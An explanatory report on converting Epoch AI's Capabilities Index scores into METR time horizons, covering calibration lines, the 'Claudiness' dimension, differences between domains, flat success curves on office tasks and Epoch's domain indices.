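The November record is hard to interpret because it came with a new scoring method. Epoch AI's September trend, extended to mid-November, gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that interval. The six extra points would make its converted horizon 2.3 times as long as the trend score implies. Some of those points may be real progress, and some may come from the new method, which treats very high benchmark scores differently. Scoring the same models with both methods would help separate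 the two.

METR's move from TH1.0 to TH1.1 shortened the measured doubling time by a fifth, so each doubling corresponds to a fifth fewer points at the same rate of score growth. No single correction factor can convert horizons between the two suites, because the move raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%.

TH2 raises the same problem with much longer tasks. The natural solution, as in benchmark stitching, is to find models that METR has measured on both suites and fit a line between the two sets of log horizons. Those models should have horizons under 16 hours, the longest that TH1.1 measures reliably.

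### When training raises scores and horizons unequally

New kinds of training can also change the conversion. Suppose developers find a method that mostly helps with mathematics and short coding problems, and the next generation gains 10 index points. Under the 5-point rule, a 10-hour horizon should grow to 40 hours. If the horizon only doubles, METR will measure 20 hours, and the doubling will have taken 10 points instead of 5.

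Developers can also train for the benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the index overestimate some models, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do it more aggressively. The results for the 17 reasoning models above are consistent with that. Three of the four open-weight models in the group have shorter horizons than the line through the group predicts. DeepSeek-R1's is 22% shorter, its May 2025 update's is 36% shorter, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking's is 31% shorter. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has a horizon 16% longer than predicted.

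Including these models in a fit changes the line. If tuning for benchmarks became more common among the leading closed models, a line fitted to earlier ones would start to overestimate horizons in general. The line could instead underestimate horizons if a new kind of training helped models mainly with long tasks, since few of the benchmarks in the index contain any.

### Keeping a line current

A converted horizon is reproducible only if its author records which versions of the data went into it. For Epoch, this means the download date and whether the scores come from the old method or the Bayesian one. For METR, it means the task suite and whether the horizons date from before or after the March 2026 correction. All the scores in a fit should come from one download. Putting a new model's score from December into a formula fitted in September mixes two scales, even though they share a name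 and anchor values.

The line needs refitting whenever the ability scale or the time horizon scale changes. If the new index is only a stretched or shifted version of the old one, refitting fully corrects for the change, as Barry's AECI lines did when Anthropic's scale was off. Refitting can't correct scores that moved by different amounts for different models, but it does put the new model and the calibration models through the same procedure.

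Recent models should count for more in the refit, but a line fitted only to them has an unreliable slope. A workable compromise is to take the slope from the full calibration set and the line's height from the newest models. In the five-model table, this would keep the slope at 5 points per doubling and raise every prediction by 14%, which is hardly enough to justify a change.

The signs of the newest residuals give the earliest warning that the conversion no longer holds. In the invented example, METR's 20 hours is half the predicted horizon. Typical errors are a factor of 1.6, so one such miss is weak evidence of a change. If the next four models also fall short, chance becomes a poor explanation, because five errors in a row would have the same sign only one time in 16 if positive and negative errors were equally likely.

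A run like that is weaker evidence if all five models come from one developer, because a developer's models tend to share strengths and weaknesses. A forecaster who had seen only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would have concluded that the 2025 rule's predictions had become far too low, while one who had seen only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex would have seen signs of the opposite.

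## Does one conversion serve every kind of work

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 on the ECI, so a conversion line predicts the same horizon for both. On TH1.1, METR measured 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5. Noise could explain one such gap, but Claude models have exceeded the line's predictions often enough to suggest that a single ability score doesn't capture everything that affects the horizon.

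### A second dimension in the scores

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI used principal component analysis to look for what a single ability score misses. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between AI models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains.

The main weighted sum of benchmark scores captures about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even (0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified), so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest, which is why a single number works as well as it does. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI is 0.90, although Epoch AI found one benchmark with a correlation of only 0.46.

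The next sum gives large positive weights to The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSWorld and OSUniverse (operating a computer) and a test of building factories in the video game Factorio. It gives large negative weights to video questions, visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The post describes this pattern as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps also bad at maths. A colleague of the post's author said that it was Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch AI therefore named the dimension "Claudiness".

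The statistical evidence for Claudiness is weak, because the component is barely larger than those the same analysis finds in random data. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores from the five most similar models, which could exaggerate similarities within model families.

The errors in the one-number fit by Ho and colleagues show much the same split. Claude models beat its predictions on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini models beat them on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images and other media.

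METR's tasks are mostly agentic software work, so they should favor models that score high on Claudiness. The line through the seven models on TH1.0 is consistent with this. Relative to their scores, the two Claude models have horizons about 1.8 times as long as those of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are at the other end of the Claudiness scale. Four models are too few to estimate that factor precisely, but it is in line with the factor of 1.5 between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

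A forecaster could add Claudiness, K, to the conversion line:

ln(horizon) = a + bC + dK

In practice this would mostly be a correction for Claude models, since they define one end of K. It also needs more data than a new model usually has. Epoch AI analysed only models with at least eight benchmark scores, while the ECI requires only four.

How long a general score will keep predicting software horizons depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so a developer that improves it gets better results everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and the scores rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them at once. A general score would then stop tracking software horizons once a large developer shifted its spending towards, say, science questions. Epoch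 AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data. It proposes finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and testing whether it correlates with general ability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

### Inferring a horizon from one overall score

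The other half of the conversion also depends on the kind of work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, contest maths, competitive programming and computer use.

METR had no new runs to work with, and for several benchmarks it had only each model's overall percentage. One percentage can't determine both the horizon h and the slope β of the success curve. METR therefore fixed β at 0.6, roughly its average on METR's own tasks, and searched for the h that satisfies

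overall score = average over all tasks of σ(0.6 × log₂(h / t))

where t is each task's human time. The logarithm is to base 2, so every doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or 1.8. (With natural logarithms, the same slope is 0.87.) For multiple-choice benchmarks, METR added a term for lucky guesses.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 5, 15, 60 and 240 minutes, and a model scores 60% overall. A model with a 60-minute horizon would have success rates of 90%, 77%, 50% and 23% on these four groups, which average 60%, so this model's horizon is an hour.

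The slope matters little at this score. If the true slope were 1.2, the horizon would be 53 minutes. But if the model scores 95%, raising the slope from 0.6 to 1.2 cuts the horizon from 34 hours to less than 10. The benchmark has no tasks longer than four hours, so the assumed slope determines how far past four hours the estimate goes.

METR ran into this problem on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems whose real slope is much steeper than 0.6. The score-only method turned o4-mini's high scores into a far longer horizon than its results on easy, medium and hard problems supported. On METR's own tasks, where the slope is right by construction, the method's estimates were within a factor of two of the published horizons and usually within 25%.

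The human times were often rough as well. For a mock version of the AIME, an American maths contest, METR's Thomas Kwa divided the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions, assuming the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. For OSWorld, METR divided the lengths of recorded demonstrations by the 72% human success rate, which makes every time estimate 38% longer. METR did not make this correction for failed attempts in its main suite.

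### Levels and growth rates by domain

| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, competitive programming, contest maths, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | a different method, based on time between failures | about 20 months |

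These figures are old, and METR's software horizons have since grown from under two hours to about a working week. The differences between domains are more useful because they can be expressed in ability points.

At 5 ECI points per doubling, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter corresponds to a gap of 27 to 33 points. If that ratio still held when GPT-5 came out, a model with a 3.6-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have had a horizon of only two to five minutes on computer tasks. This fits METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind, since the record ECI score rose by 8 to 16 points a year over that period.

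The number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon also varies by domain. The ECI record has risen by 15.5 points a year since April 2024, so a doubling time of 2 months means 2.6 points per doubling, and one of 6 months means 7.8. The software figure of 5 is near the middle, and applying it to a domain at either end would get the growth of horizons wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The conversion can't be used for driving, because the benchmarks behind the ECI don't test driving software.

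Later evidence still shows wide gaps between domains. In January 2026, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours for software tasks. METR also wrote that it mostly builds tasks that AI models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. If other benchmark makers choose tasks the same way, the domains with good data will be the ones where progress is fast. METR raised the same concern in its 2025 study, noting that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, mostly depend on skills that no benchmark in the study covered.

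Even within machine learning, the level of the conversion line depends on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's horizon in *WeirdML Time Horizons* is 22.3 hours, six times METR's figure and a difference equivalent to 13 ECI points, partly because the two assume different reference people. Moving the line up by a constant would correct for that, but the tasks also differ, and a single trend line fits the WeirdML horizons from June 2023 to February 2026, with no speed-up in 2024.

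### Where longer tasks aren't much harder

A time horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's July 2025 study dropped a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models had a slope β below 0.25, meaning that each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

Video questions failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this figure reflects the weak effect of video length more than any skill with long videos. A question about an hour-long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip. To check whether irrelevant footage explained the result, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with the relevant segments labeled. Success fell by only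 0.9 percentage points per doubling of the relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to a job's price, although expensive jobs presumably take longer. METR still had no explanation for this in January 2026.

The broadest challenge comes from office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of each job rated the answers from 1 to 9 and reported how long the task takes. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

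Success fell only slowly with task length. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points for a typical task. This is a slope of 0.08 per doubling, a third of METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon. None of the 22 job families reached that minimum, and their slopes varied so much that Mertens and colleagues consider the relation between success and duration "not portable" from one family to another.

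On a curve this flat, a small change in the success rate causes a large change in the horizon. The 50% horizon would be more than 100,000 times as long as the 80% horizon, whereas on METR's tasks the ratio is about five. A gain of two percentage points in the success rate doubles the horizon. Mertens and colleagues therefore got a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's, even though the failure rate took more than two years to halve. When they counted only answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time fell to 1.6 months, but the failure rate took longer to halve. For this reason, they prefer to report the change in success rates.

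Errors in the reported times could have flattened the curve, but a typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to close the gap with METR's data, which Mertens and colleagues think is implausible. Dropping METR's shortest tasks barely narrows the gap, lowering the slope of METR's data per tenfold increase only from 1.08 to 0.99. (METR's average of 0.6 per doubling is steeper still, at about 2.0 per tenfold increase. The 1.08 is probably lower because it pools weak and strong models in one curve.) Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap is that METR's tasks have definite right answers, while office work is more open-ended.

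The format of the test may matter as much as the occupation. Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of 0.29, almost the same as the average for all jobs, so the curve for software work was also flat in this data. Each task had to fit into a single prompt with all the information it needed, and the models could write at most 700 words. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should have hurt performance more on long tasks and made the curve steeper. But a self-contained prompt also removes the searching, file handling and debugging in which an AI agent's mistakes accumulate. Most of a task that takes a person two days may be that kind of work, and the model only had to write the final answer.

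BRIDGE's data suggest the same for professional work. Liu and colleagues found a much lower average discrimination for GDPval's tasks than for METR's. With their conversion line, these averages imply that the 50% horizon is 2.8 times the 80% horizon for GDPval-like tasks, but only 1.3 times for METR-like ones. Part of the difference is an artefact of grading, because a language model graded GDPval and grading errors make success look less dependent on ability.

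### Work that depends on judgment

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues warn that AI models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. Some of the update's tasks call for judgment and have no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs, and METR staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

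The models are improving at this work. METR rated the designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But these ratings don't include how long the work takes a person, so nobody can place them on a conversion line. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in 2024 on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify, so the ECI could keep rising steeply while judgment improves slowly. OpenAI has similarly reported that its models do worse on the work its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks.

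Naam estimated the gap between benchmarks and company work. For matching models at 80% success, horizons converted from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 corresponds to 25 ECI points. Several differences contribute to these ratios, since company tasks are messier than METR's, the converted horizons are extrapolations, and the 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. The ratios are therefore too uncertain to use as a correction, but they are large enough to rule out reading a converted horizon as hours of ordinary research work.

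### Epoch's domain indices

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. Using them might avoid the problem, since a software score should predict software horizons better than a general score would.

Epoch AI scales every domain index to the level of the general index. A model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on maths benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The maths index therefore measures a model's maths relative to other models, and can't be used to tell whether AI is better at maths than at software.

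Suppose that typical models could handle two-hour software tasks but only ten-minute cybersecurity tasks. Their scores on the two indices would still be about equal, because the indices are scaled to match. A score of 155 would then correspond to two hours in software and ten minutes in cybersecurity, and a line fitted to METR's software horizons would overestimate the cybersecurity horizon by a factor of 12.

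For software, the solution is to fit a new line from software ECI scores to METR's horizons. This requires no new timing of humans and should reduce the error for models with uneven strengths. When a forecaster predicted Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from mostly coding and agentic benchmarks, Claude models no longer had longer horizons than the fitted line predicted. A domain index also helps with specialised models, which can get low general scores despite being very capable in their own field.

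The domain indices are noisier than the general ECI. The maths and software indices use a subset of the general ECI's benchmarks, and a model qualifies with scores between 5% and 95% on just two benchmarks in the domain. With so few results, one score that a developer chose to publish can shift the index by several points, and a 5-point increase doubles the predicted horizon. The cybersecurity index also includes benchmarks that aren't in the general ECI, so it can cover models that have no general score.

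### Choosing a score and a calibration

| What the user wants to predict | Score to use | Timed human data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's next software horizon | General ECI | None beyond METR's |
| The same, for a model with lopsided strengths | Software ECI, with its own line | None beyond METR's |
| Hours in a field that has a benchmark with human times | General or domain score, with a line fitted to horizons from that benchmark | Times for the benchmark's tasks, or at least their distribution |
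| Hours in a field without one | General or domain score, with a new calibration | Times for a new set of tasks, from people who do the work |

In the third case, METR's score-only method can estimate the horizons. It works best for models that score near the middle of the benchmark, so models above about 90% or below 10% should be left out of the calibration set. Errors in the human times also carry over into the result. Ideally, the people timed should be like METR's, skilled but new to the task, because otherwise the hours in the two fields won't be comparable.

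A new calibration takes a lot of human work, because people must complete tasks ranging from minutes to longer than the best model's horizon. A small pilot can show whether it is worth doing. The pilot could compare the success rates of a model with a one-hour horizon on 15-minute and four-hour tasks. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, the model should succeed on 77% of the short tasks and 23% of the long ones. The rates would be 62% and 38% at METR's minimum slope of 0.25, and 54% and 46% at the slope that Mertens and colleagues found. With 50 unrelated tasks of each length, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 10 points. That is precise enough to distinguish METR's usual slope from the minimum, but determining a slope near the minimum would take more tasks.

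If the curve turns out to be flat, the ability score can still predict the success rate. Mertens and colleagues report that the best models' success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The ECI record rose by about 19 points in that time. So for this kind of work, each 10-point rise in ECI corresponded to about 5 more tasks in every hundred that a manager would accept without edits.
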